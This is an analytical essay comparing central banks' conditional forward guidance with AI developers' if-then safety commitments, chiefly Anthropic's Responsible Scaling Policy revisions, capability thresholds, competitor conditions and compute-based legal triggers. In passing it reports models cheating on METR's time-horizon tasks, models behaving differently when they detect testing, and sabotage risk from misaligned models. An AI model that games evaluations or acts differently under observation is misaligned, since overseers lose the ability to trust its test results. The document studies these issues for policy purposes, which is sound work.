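- The Bank's Monetary Policy Committee thought that inflation 18 to 24 months ahead was more likely than not to be 2.5 percent or higher.
- The public's medium-term expectations of inflation were no longer "sufficiently well anchored".
- The Bank's Financial Policy Committee judged that low rates posed a serious threat to financial stability that regulators could not contain by other means.

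These conditions gave the Bank much more latitude than the unemployment figure did. The committee that had made the promise would judge the first two, and another of the Bank's committees would judge the third. In *Forward guidance by the Monetary Policy Committee* (2013), the Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the British government's official forecasts, compared its own forecast with the Bank's conditions. The comparison was a useful check, but it could not establish whether the inflation knockout applied, because that depended on what the Monetary Policy Committee believed.

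Central Banking's *Turning forward guidance into 20:20 vision* objected that the Bank had reduced a complicated decision to one indicator and had not said what would follow the first rate increase. The first objection soon proved well founded, as unemployment fell faster than the Bank had forecast and the Bank replaced the threshold within months. Coenen and colleagues conclude that unemployment had proved an unreliable measure of spare capacity in the labour market, as it had in the United States.

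Strictly speaking, neither central bank broke its promise. Each had promised only not to raise rates before unemployment reached the threshold, and neither raised them earlier. But both then changed what they told people to watch, so a business that had planned around the unemployment figure lost that guide just before it needed it.

### Australia states a condition and people hear a date

In March 2020 the Reserve Bank of Australia (RBA) announced that it would not raise its interest rate until the country was making progress towards full employment and the bank was confident that inflation would be "sustainably" between 2 and 3 percent. From November it required actual inflation, rather than forecast inflation, to be sustainably in that range. It also gave a view on timing, which it changed repeatedly.

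| Date | What the RBA said about timing |
|---|---|
| March 2020 | Rates likely to stay at this level for "an extended period" |
| November 2020 | No increase expected for "at least three years" |
| February 2021 | Conditions not expected to hold "until 2024 at the earliest" |
| July 2021 | Conditions will not hold before 2024 in the "central scenario" |
| November 2021 | No change until 2024 still possible, but so is an earlier increase |
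| May 2022 | The RBA raises its rate by 0.25 percentage points |

By its own account, the Reserve Bank of Australia (RBA) kept to its condition for raising rates. By May 2022 inflation was above the target range and likely to stay there, and labour costs were rising faster. Yet many people believed that the bank had promised not to raise rates before 2024 and had broken its word. In its review, the RBA concluded that the date had come to dominate how people understood the guidance, and that this had considerably damaged its reputation.

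Its officials had tried to correct the impression. In February 2021 a journalist asked the governor, Philip Lowe, about his "pledge", and he replied, "I haven't pledged anything." Three months later his deputy said the decision would depend on the state of the economy, not on the date. Neither remark changed the impression, because official statements kept repeating the year.

The public had some grounds for its reading. The RBA was also trying to hold down the yield on a government bond that matured in April 2024. That policy made sense only if investors expected rates to stay low until about then, so the bank had a reason to keep its date in line with the bond's. A memorable date also helped the bank until its forecast went wrong. The bank had considered describing the uncertainty more fully, but worried that this would "muddy" its message of support and weaken the policy.

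The review doesn't establish how many people misunderstood, because it relies on media and market commentary rather than a survey of the public. It suggests that different audiences interpreted the message differently. In about February 2021, market prices began to imply some chance of a rate increase before 2024, and investors grew more sceptical as the year went on. The misunderstanding was probably worst among people who did not follow interest rates for a living.

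The condition had its own problems because "sustainably" called for a judgment. The RBA tried to explain the word by pointing to wages, and Lowe said in March 2021 that wage growth would probably need to exceed 3 percent. Many commentators took this for a new target, and some later thought the bank had waited too long for evidence about wages. The RBA decided with hindsight that it should have left out wages and the word "sustainably" and promised only not to raise rates until inflation was between 2 and 3 percent. That promise would have been easier to verify, and the bank could still have kept rates low for longer.

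CEDA's *The curious case of RBA forward guidance* (2022) reports that attacks on the bank's credibility over the episode strengthened calls for an independent review, which the government announced in July 2022. The RBA Review (2023) was the first independent and comprehensive review of the bank since the 1990s.

The RBA now prefers conditions to dates, and expects any period it does give to be short. Short periods had worked well in another of its programmes, in which it bought government bonds in phases. The first phase was $100 billion at $5 billion a week, or 20 weeks. Before each phase ended, the RBA explained what would influence its next decision. It says this arrangement allowed the purchases to end fairly smoothly.

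### How investors and forecasters responded

Coenen and colleagues compared the forms of guidance used in several advanced economies when the central bank's rate was 1 percent or lower. They first looked at two-year government bonds on days when an economic figure, such as inflation or unemployment, differed from what analysts had expected. If investors believe that rates will stay put for two years, such news should barely affect these bonds. They then used monthly surveys of professional forecasters to measure how far apart predictions of short-term interest rates were. Without guidance, the gap between the high and low predictions averaged 0.54 percentage points.

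| Form of guidance | Reaction of bond yields to news | Change in forecasters' disagreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | (baseline) |
| Qualitative | 0.44 | −0.10 (statistically unclear) |
| Date less than 18 months away | 1.25 | +0.01 (statistically unclear) |
| Economic condition | 0.22 | −0.27 |
| Date more than 18 months away | 0.08 | −0.57 |

Distant dates had the largest effect. They almost stopped bond yields from reacting to news and nearly eliminated disagreement about short-term rates. Conditions reduced that disagreement about half as much, but only they also reduced disagreement about long-term rates, inflation and economic growth. Vague statements did very little. Close dates made yields react more strongly to news than no guidance did, which Coenen and colleagues call "somewhat puzzling". They suggest that investors were already looking past the date to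 what the bank would do next.

Stable expectations under a distant date show that investors believed the bank, but also that they stopped adjusting to new information, which is harmful if the date turns out to be wrong. When the promise instead depends on a condition such as the unemployment rate, news about unemployment should change expectations. Coenen and colleagues favour conditions partly for this reason.

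Their evidence on conditions is thinner than their evidence on dates. In their sample, every central bank that used conditions was also buying bonds on a large scale, which may have made its guidance more believable. They still found a larger effect for distant dates when they compared only periods with such purchases. The best-known conditions in the sample, the American and British ones, relied on unemployment, so the results are weak evidence about conditions that are harder to observe. Both tests measured what people believed while the guidance was in force, not whether they were right.

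### Why a date is harder to keep

In *Threshold-based forward guidance*, Boneva, Harrison and Waldron (2015) used a mathematical model of the economy to compare time-based and threshold-based promises when events depart from the forecast. In the model, a sudden fall in demand pushes the central bank's interest rate to zero. The bank promises to keep it there either for a fixed time or until inflation or the output gap reaches a threshold, then returns to choosing the best policy at each moment.

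Suppose the bank expects a recovery in two years and promises two years of low rates. If the recovery takes one year, rates stay too low for another year, and the bank has a strong reason to break its promise. If the recovery takes three years, the promise runs out a year too early. A threshold ends the promise sooner when the economy does well and later when it does badly. In the model, this makes inflation and output more stable and gives the bank much less reason to break its promise. With well-chosen thresholds, the results are almost as good as under an ideal promise that the bank could never break.

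That is a strong argument for conditions, because a promise's credibility depends on how much its maker wants to break it as well as on how easily people can check the trigger.

The result depends on people being able to see whether the economy has reached the threshold. One of the thresholds in the model is on the output gap, which the Bank of England rejected because nobody can observe it. Boneva and colleagues also assume that the public fully believes the promise and never expects the bank to make another like it. They stress that the bank has to explain what will happen when the economy reaches the threshold, as well as announce the number.

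The choice of indicator also matters. Coenen and colleagues simulated a promise by the European Central Bank to keep rates low until inflation reached 1.9 percent. When they used a broad price index, the first rate increase came in the first quarter of 2018. When they used consumer prices, it came nine months later, although both are reasonable measures of inflation.

They recommend indicators that are reliable, available promptly, easy to explain and "independently verifiable". A central bank's own inflation forecast is not independently verifiable, which is a weakness of the American and British conditions too. Outside forecasts are easier to verify but can be circular, because they depend partly on what people expect the bank to do.

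### How much applies to AI developers

The American and British unemployment thresholds were verifiable, but both central banks dropped them as unemployment came down. The unemployment rate had stopped tracking what mattered, and nothing prevented the banks from replacing it. Boneva and colleagues quote Charles Bean, then a deputy governor of the Bank of England, who argued in 2013 that a committee with "a regular turnover of members" could not credibly bind its future members. Company management changes too, and AI developers can rewrite their own frameworks, as Anthropic has done. If a commitment uses a public statistic, outsiders can at least see how close it was to the threshold when the promisor changed the rule.

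In most other respects, central banks have an easier task than AI developers. Statistical agencies measure unemployment, whereas a developer often tests its own models. A central bank's interest rate is public, so anyone can check whether the bank did what it said it would, which is much harder to check for a developer's internal work. Bond prices also indicate daily whether investors believe a central bank, and no market of comparable depth does this for promises about AI safeguards.

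The central-bank record probably makes conditional promises look more dependable than they would be in AI. Unlike a central bank, an AI developer can lose customers to a rival by keeping a promise. Central banks can also often correct their mistakes. If a bank raises rates too late, it can raise them faster afterwards, though people will have paid higher prices in the meantime. A developer that releases a dangerous model, or lets someone steal its weights, may be unable to undo the harm.

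The Australian experience may carry over more directly, because it concerns how people interpret a promise. A developer might announce that it will not release a model until its safeguards are adequate, "which we expect by March". If the safeguards are ready in January, releasing the model then could look like a breach. If they aren't ready in March, the developer will face pressure from customers who have planned around that month. It could avoid some of this confusion by announcing the date of its next review, as the RBA did with its bond purchases, instead of a release date.

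## The conditions AI developers have set: capability levels and rivals' conduct

AI developers have mostly tied their conditional promises to what their models can do, for which there is no official statistic like the unemployment rate. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, issued the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies had followed by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. By July 2026 Anthropic had revised its policy eight times, usually with an explanation, so outsiders can see how its thresholds changed as its models improved.

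Anthropic's policy sorts safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 was the baseline for every Anthropic model until May 2025. The stricter ASL-3 calls for protection against persistent attempts to misuse a model, and against theft of its weights by criminals, terrorists and most other non-state attackers. Anthropic left the higher levels largely undefined and planned to define them as its models approached them.

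### From a described threat to a declared crossing

The steps are easiest to follow in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version in which the company promised to stop if it could not put the required safeguards in place. The policy's threshold for weapons is a good example.

Anthropic first describes a threat: the attacker, the route to the attack, the obstacle that the AI model might remove, and the harm that would follow. In this case, the attacker has only basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, and wants to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anyone can read and dispute that description. Anthropic must also make a compelling case that it has not overlooked another serious threat, but outsiders can assess that case only if they can see it.

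Anthropic also has to decide how much help is too much. It set the threshold at "significantly" helping such a person, compared with what the same person could do with the online resources of 2023, some funding and up to a year. In its notes, it conceded that this comparison is hard to make in practice and that it was unsure how to choose a specific threshold. It therefore kept a list of specific abilities that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards. The list is confidential, though Anthropic planned to share it with bodies such as government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Secrecy makes sense, because an attacker could learn from the list which kinds of help matter most. But it means the public can read only the general wording of the trigger, not the list that would settle a close case.

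The third step is to choose the tests. The first version of Anthropic's policy relied on tests specified in advance. Anthropic dropped them in October 2024 because, according to the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), fixed tests might miss new risks or be too cautious, and its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. Since then, the company has had to argue that a model is far enough from the threshold, using whatever tests best support the argument. This is probably better science, but it leaves outsiders with no fixed pass mark to hold the company to.

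Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required full testing when a model became "notably more capable" than the last fully tested model. That meant either a fourfold rise in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms, or six months' worth of improvements made after the main training run. Anthropic counted those improvements in calendar time because it had no way to measure their effect, so its condition-based policy also relied on a time-based trigger.

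The clearest breach on record also involved a deadline. Anthropic's (2026) page of policy updates lists several ways the company fell short in the policy's first year. It finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's best performance, and the tests in one domain were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy called for. Anthropic judged that all of these lapses posed minimal risk. Anyone with the test dates could confirm the delay, but judging the other lapses takes expertise and access to the tests. Anthropic responded to the missed deadline by doubling the interval to six months.

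The fourth step is to interpret the results. Anthropic's researchers test versions of the model without its safety training, since an attacker might remove or bypass that training. They also try the prompts, tools and extra training that a realistic attacker could use, and forecast how much the results might improve before the next round of tests. The public receives a summary, which may not show whether the testers got the model's best performance. Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested.

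Finally, someone has to declare whether the model has crossed the threshold. Under version 2.2, the chief executive and a designated employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, made that decision and reported it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. If the model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready, the company could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If it couldn't do that, it had to withdraw the model or delete its weights, depending on which protection was missing. It also had to pause training any model at least as capable until ASL-3 security was in place.

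Outsiders learn that a model has crossed a capability threshold when the company announces it. When the company announces nothing, they have much less evidence to tell whether the model is safely below the threshold or the company interpreted an uncertain result in its own favor.

### When the tests stop giving answers

Anthropic found that the fourth step failed in practice. When it announced version 3.0 of the policy in February 2026, it wrote that preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated" (Anthropic, 2026). Some models had clearly approached a threshold, but the company could not establish whether they had passed it, a situation it called the "zone of ambiguity".

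Anthropic gave the example of biology, where its models had learned enough to pass most of the tests it could run quickly and easily. It could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the test results did not show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

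A trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, shows that even a careful experiment can be inconclusive. They gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks resembling the steps needed to produce a virus. Some could use AI models, while the others had only the internet. About four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with about five in the other group (6.6 percent).

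The AI group did no better, which is some evidence that the mid-2025 models tested did not turn novices into capable laboratory workers. But with so few successes, a trial of this size could easily miss a doubling in the success rate, and stronger models soon replaced the ones it tested. The trial therefore cannot establish that later models are below Anthropic's threshold.

Software tasks are quicker to test than laboratory work, but the results can vary even more. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR gave figures of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated.

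Treating a cheating run as a failure lowers the estimate, and treating it as a success raises it. Both choices are defensible, because a model that cheats has not done the task but may have been able to. If a framework had set a threshold at 40 hours, roughly a working week, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been well below it under one scoring rule and well above it under the other two. METR published all three figures, so outsiders could see how much the scoring rule mattered. A developer that published only one would have decided whether the model crossed the threshold without outsiders knowing that there was a choice.

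Anthropic had the same difficulty with the lower of its two thresholds for AI research. Under version 2.2, a model crossed this threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed it. The company added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

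For one of those assessments, Anthropic surveyed its own staff and described the survey in the model's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release. Staff are well placed to judge because they know the job and use the model every day. But they work for the company whose obligations depend on their answers, and outsiders cannot repeat the survey. Anthropic supplemented the survey and similar judgments by publishing a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, as it had promised when it launched the previous model.

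### Safeguards unless the danger can be ruled out

Version 2.2 required Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it could not show that the model was far enough below it. This kind of condition is a precautionary trigger. It shifts the burden of proof to the developer, so the safeguards apply even when the evidence about whether the model is dangerous is inconclusive.

On this basis, Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to some of its models in May 2025. The safeguards included classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check users' questions and the model's answers and block dangerous material.

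A made-up example shows the benefits and drawbacks of such a rule. Suppose developers test 100 models, 10 of which are dangerous. All 10 pass a quick biology test, but so do 60 of the 90 harmless ones. A slower laboratory trial flags 4 of the dangerous models and 3 harmless ones.

| Rule | Dangerous models that get safeguards | Harmless models that get safeguards | Share of safeguarded models that are dangerous |
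|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards unless the quick test rules out danger | 10 of 10 | 60 of 90 | 14% |
| Safeguards only if the trial shows danger | 4 of 10 | 3 of 90 | 57% |

The precautionary rule catches six more dangerous models but raises 57 more false alarms. It is the better rule if missing a dangerous model does more than 9.5 times as much harm as a false alarm. The extra false alarms are easy to accept when each one means running some classifiers and inconveniencing some legitimate biologists, but if a false alarm halts development for years, the rule may do more harm than it prevents.

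That difference largely explains what happened to the policy. Anthropic found that it could put ASL-3 in place alone and at reasonable cost. It did not expect to manage this at higher levels, which required protection against the spies and hackers of powerful states. It cited a report in which RAND, a research institute, called the highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible" and said that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

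Outsiders also learn less when a developer announces that it cannot rule out a danger than when it announces that it has found one (see the last column of the table). Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it concluded that its own uncertainty made a weak case for asking them to.

A precautionary trigger does make verification easier, because outsiders who can't measure a model's abilities themselves can still look for flaws in an argument that the model is safe. If the rule requires the developer to publish that argument, a missing or weak one is a sign that the safeguards are due. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy only partly allowed this check, because Anthropic promised to publish summaries but kept the right to decide whether the argument succeeded.

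OpenAI has used similar reasoning for its cyber thresholds. On 7 August 2026 it said that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached "Critical", the level above "High" in its framework. On 1 September, 25 days later, it named Astra its first model at that level in *Path to Astra*. Both dates are public, but only people with access to the model could have tested whether it had crossed the threshold by 7 August. The admission is more believable than a denial would have been, because a company that declares a crossing takes on extra duties and attracts attention from regulators. Declaring one may also impress customers, however, which weakens this argument.

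An earlier dispute involving OpenAI was about whether one condition or two triggered a set of safeguards. In February 2026 the company treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High in cyber capability as a precaution. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, read OpenAI's framework as requiring safeguards against a model acting against its operators' wishes whenever cyber capability was High, and claimed that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, which this one had not shown.

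Better drafting would have settled whether the framework contained one condition or two. But if it contained two, outsiders still had no independent way to check the model's autonomy. OpenAI's precaution on cyber capability could also achieve little if the company could wait for firmer evidence on autonomy, because the rule would not apply until both conditions were met.

### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

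When crossing a threshold has stricter consequences, a developer that judges its own models has more to lose by declaring that it has crossed one. Williams and Freund report this as one of the justifications for Anthropic's rewrite. Reaching the higher thresholds would have required very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that it had reached them, which could give the public a misleading picture of the risk. The same problem arises in Oh and Garfinkel's model, where a central bank misreports its private forecast. Ambiguous tests make it worse, because a developer can resolve each doubt in its own favour without lying.

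The rewrite was the largest of several changes to the policy's conditions.

| Version | In effect from | Main change to the conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Sets capability levels, tests and a promise to pause if safeguards are not ready |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Replaces fixed tests with an argument that the model is far from the threshold; turns the threshold for autonomy into a checkpoint that only prompts more testing |
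| 2.1 | March 2025 | Splits the AI research threshold in two; adds one for help to state weapons programmes |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Narrows the group of insiders whom ASL-3 security must stop |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Drops the promise to pause; adds public goals, regular risk reports and conditions about competitors |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clarifies the AI research threshold; states that Anthropic remains free to pause |
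| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revises the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Revises the AI research threshold again |

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Alone, it will maintain at least its ASL-3 protections. The more demanding safeguards, including security against most state attackers, became recommendations that Anthropic does not promise to follow unless others do. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals that Anthropic describes as ambitious but not binding. In Risk Reports, due every three to six months, the company assesses the danger from its models and explains its reasons for going ahead. Anthropic thus replaced a state-contingent promise about its conduct with a time-based promise to publish. Outsiders can easily check whether a report appeared on time, but not whether it is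 any good.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first. A company that has promised to pause risks public anger if it releases a model without adequate safeguards, but one that publishes a report admitting high risk may attract much less attention. They feared Anthropic would be more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks and that rivals would cite its example to weaken their own promises. They thought Anthropic could have kept more unconditional commitments, such as minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals. They also pointed out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public reports, with outside review required only in narrow circumstances.

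On reflection they took a more favourable view. As they saw it, Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and then invoke its escape clause, or drop it openly and explain why. They preferred the last option to a promise that the company would not follow. They valued the reports because these cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, and they noted that the company had not lowered any safeguard already in place. They had doubted all along that Anthropic would pause. If well-informed observers doubted it, the promise had lost much of its credibility before the company withdrew it.

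Holden Karnofsky, who published a primer on if-then commitments in 2024, led the rewrite as an Anthropic employee and defended it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that their models would cross the higher thresholds within two years, and he saw no plausible way to have the required protections ready by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or doing something equally drastic. He thought that a pause by one company would make it look alarmist and help its rivals raise money and recruit staff. He also argued that the original idea wrongly assumed a single line that companies would reach early enough to prevent serious risk but late enough to convince everyone else that the risk was real. More than nine months after Anthropic activated ASL-3, it still lacked compelling evidence that the danger was high.

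Karnofsky believes that targets change a company's behaviour most when they are ambitious but achievable. The goal of making Claude hard to trick into helping with weapons focused effort across Anthropic. The higher security goals were out of reach, so in his view they distorted planning and risk assessment. He expects more honest reports now that admitting a danger no longer triggers an extreme penalty. This is plausible and follows from the theory of hidden conditions. But Anthropic removed the incentive to misreport by removing the promised action, so the public may be less protected from the risk even if it is reported more accurately.

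Critics replied that Anthropic employees had repeatedly told them the policy was binding on the company, and that people had made career decisions on that understanding. They had expected the company to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to abandon the if-then structure. Some argued that a company cannot claim to be careful while moving as fast as careless rivals. Others thought that a promise is not a commitment if its maker can rewrite it at any time. Karnofsky answered that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what. However, he regretted that the original version had given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment.

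The text supports both readings. Version 2.2 opens by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards, and it sets out when training must pause. The escape clause is in a footnote near the end. As with the Reserve Bank of Australia's 2024 date, most people would remember the prominent statement and miss the qualification.

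The critics' point about rewriting is a strong one on either reading. A developer with unlimited power to revise a commitment can escape it whenever it likes. Anthropic publishes each change and its reasons, which is better than making changes unannounced, but under version 3.4 it only has to publish a new text by the day it takes effect. A fixed notice period would be easy for outsiders to check and would stop the company from changing a condition just as a model was about to meet it.

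On 10 February 2026 Anthropic reported that it was increasingly hard to rule out that its models had crossed the lower of its two thresholds for AI research. Two weeks later it abolished that threshold and kept one close to the old upper one. The timing looks suspicious, although crossing the lower threshold would not by itself have forced a pause. It would have required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written case that the company had reduced the risks of a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its makers did not intend. The sabotage report covered some of the same material.

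Anthropic then revised the surviving threshold in April and again in July. In version 3.4, a model crosses it if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. A model also crosses it if the pace of AI progress doubles, so that two years of progress happen in one, and the automation of research plausibly accounts for much of the increase. If a normal year brings the equivalent of 9 times more computing power, a year at double the pace would bring the equivalent of 81 times more.

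The July revision added that a constant or slowing rate of progress would not count as crossing the threshold, even if Anthropic estimated that progress would have been far slower without AI. The company reasoned that such a trend might simply continue, whereas the threshold is meant to mark a runaway acceleration. This reasoning is coherent, but it excludes a case that some readers would have counted as a crossing. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Outsiders can follow the overall pace of progress on public tests, but they can't see how much of it comes from AI doing research and how much from new staff or more computers.

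In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had activated part of its safety policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of a Financial Times report. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, criticised the company for racing towards AI that can build itself. This summary is weak evidence for the details, but it suggests that the public still learns that a threshold has been crossed when the company chooses to announce it.

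### Conditions about other companies

Conditions about competitors, like the escape clause in Karnofsky's primer, are meant to keep careful developers from losing ground to careless ones. Anthropic has always made some allowance for this, and has since expanded that allowance.

| Version | What has to be true of other developers | What follows if it is true | What follows if nobody can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
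| 1.0 (2023) | A clearly bad actor is advancing so recklessly that catastrophe is imminent | Anthropic may loosen its restrictions | The restrictions stay |
| 2.2 (2025) | Another developer has passed, or is about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards, and seriously endangers the world | Anthropic may lower its required safeguards | The safeguards stay |
| 3.4 (2026) | No competitor will soon match Anthropic's highly capable model, or all competitors with such models have strong safeguards | Anthropic must delay its own work if necessary | Anthropic has no duty to delay |

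As the last column shows, a lack of information about rivals left Anthropic's safeguards in force under the older versions but leaves the company free to proceed under the new one. Under version 2.2, Anthropic could avoid the stricter safeguards only by proving that a model was safe. It now has to delay only if it has "clear evidence" of its lead or "strong evidence" of its competitors' safeguards.

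Anthropic changed its policy in advance instead of using the escape clause in version 2.2. That clause would have required it to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and to press the US government for regulation. Anthropic still says the situation it fears, in which a careful developer stops while others go ahead without strong protections, has not yet arisen.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) introduced the appendix that sets out these conditions, and version 3.4 retains it. Two of them can require a delay. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. "Highly capable" refers to the AI research threshold that the company has found hard to define. The obligation ends once Anthropic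 no longer believes it has a significant lead, so when it starts and when it ends both depend on the company's estimate of its competitors' progress.

The other delay applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model can make an equally strong case for its safety. Anthropic must then match or exceed those companies' overall reduction of risk, and wait if it cannot. This condition is hard to meet because Anthropic needs evidence about every such competitor, so one secretive company is enough to prevent the obligation from arising. If there were four such competitors, and Anthropic had an independent 80 percent chance of finding strong evidence of good safeguards at each, it would find that evidence for all four only 41 percent of the time.

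Neither condition covers the situation that worries people most, in which several companies are about equally advanced and at least one is careless. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it has not promised to.

To check either condition, an outsider would need to know about the unreleased models of Anthropic and all its competitors. Published test scores and release dates give some idea of who is ahead, but they lag behind what companies use internally and reveal little about security. Anthropic concedes in the appendix that it will often lack the information to determine whether a scenario applies. Karnofsky gives the same reason for keeping the conditions modest. He thinks it is very hard for Anthropic to know the state of its competitors' safeguards, or even the capabilities of models they are still training or using only internally. He also thinks a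 promise to pause unless competitors were proven careless could commit Anthropic to a large sacrifice that nobody thought wise.

These conditions also give competitors reasons to mislead. A company could hide its progress so that Anthropic believes it has a lead and delays for longer, or exaggerate its progress and give Anthropic grounds to stop waiting. Anthropic hopes that careful developers will make their safety efforts easy for others to verify, so that each can rely on the rest. That could work among companies that all want restraint, but it depends on outside checking that none of them can yet count on.

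Another condition is easier to verify. Anthropic commits to making a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it reduces an important risk much better than Anthropic's equivalent and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost. A competitor has good reason to advertise such a safeguard, and independent researchers can sometimes test it by trying to break it. But Anthropic promises only the effort, and it expressly reserves the right to continue development and deployment in the meantime.

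## Triggers that outsiders can measure: compute, revenue and prediction error

Outsiders can rarely see a model's abilities or a rival's safeguards, so lawmakers and some developers use proxy triggers. Even a correctly measured trigger can be met when there is no danger, or not be met when there is.

### A bond that pays on air pressure

Both errors occur in storm insurance. A catastrophe bond is a loan that the borrower does not have to repay in full if a specified disaster happens. Investors accept that risk in return for high interest. For many of these bonds, repayment depends on measurements of the disaster rather than its cost, because surveying the damage takes months and invites disputes.

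In 2024 the World Bank issued a bond that gave Jamaica $150 million of hurricane cover over four storm seasons. The trigger is the air pressure at a storm's centre as the storm crosses mapped areas around the island. Lower pressure generally means stronger winds.

Hurricane Beryl passed just south of Jamaica in July 2024, tearing off roofs and ruining crops. The air pressure in the marked areas did not fall low enough to trigger the bond, so it paid nothing. Hurricane Melissa struck the west of the island in October 2025 as a Category 5 storm, and the bond paid the full $150 million. The World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank estimated the physical damage from Melissa at $8.8 billion, so the payment covered less than 2 percent of it.

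Insurers call the mismatch between measurement and loss "basis risk". Jamaica had bought the bond for rare, extreme storms and had savings, credit and regional insurance for lesser ones. Not paying for Beryl was consistent with that purpose, though it would count as a failure if the bond were supposed to pay whenever a hurricane did serious damage. A trigger loose enough to pay for Beryl would also have cost more in interest.

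An AI developer decides how to train its model and usually does the measuring too, so it can change a proxy for danger without changing the danger itself. Jamaica's government, by contrast, cannot lower the pressure inside a hurricane and does not measure it.

### Training compute

The most common proxy in AI law is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains that compute is appealing because regulators can track the scarce chips and large amounts of energy that large training runs need, and because more compute had reliably produced more capable models for several years.

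The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The provider must then notify the European Commission, but can try to show that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, so compute alone doesn't settle the classification. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in a US executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

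The developer counts the operations, but outsiders can estimate the total by multiplying four numbers: the chips used, the seconds they ran, each chip's top speed, and utilisation, the share of that speed the chips achieved in practice. Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2* reports that Microsoft completed the first stage of training for one of its models in 38 days (about 3.3 million seconds) on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips. Each chip can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, and about twice as many in the less precise 8-bit arithmetic. The other figures in this table are assumptions.

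| Arithmetic | Utilisation | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 30% | 3.9 × 10^25 |
| 16-bit | 50% | 6.6 × 10^25 |
| 8-bit | 30% | 7.9 × 10^25 |
| 8-bit | 50% | 1.3 × 10^26 |

Every estimate is well above the European threshold. Even if the run used 16-bit arithmetic, the total would fall below that threshold only if utilisation were under 8 percent, which is unlikely because it would waste so much expensive hardware. Whether the run crossed the Californian threshold depends on details that only Microsoft knows.

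A second method estimates compute from the size of the model and the amount of text used to train it. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter, or weight, for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on the 15 trillion tokens that Caputo gives as typical of leading models, would need about 9 × 10^24 operations. That is just under the European threshold, and a developer that wanted to stay below it could train on slightly less text with little effect on the model's performance.

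Developers can also stay below a compute threshold in subtler ways. They can train a small model on the answers of a large one, which gives the small model some of the large one's ability with much less computation. Or they can move work from pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, to later stages that teach it to solve problems. Caputo thought counting these later stages would stretch the Act's wording quite far, but the Act's preamble mentions fine-tuning and generating artificial training data, and SB 53 also counts later training.

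Neither law counts the computation a finished model uses to answer a question. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and do better on hard problems when they have more time. A model can therefore become more capable in use while its training compute stays the same.

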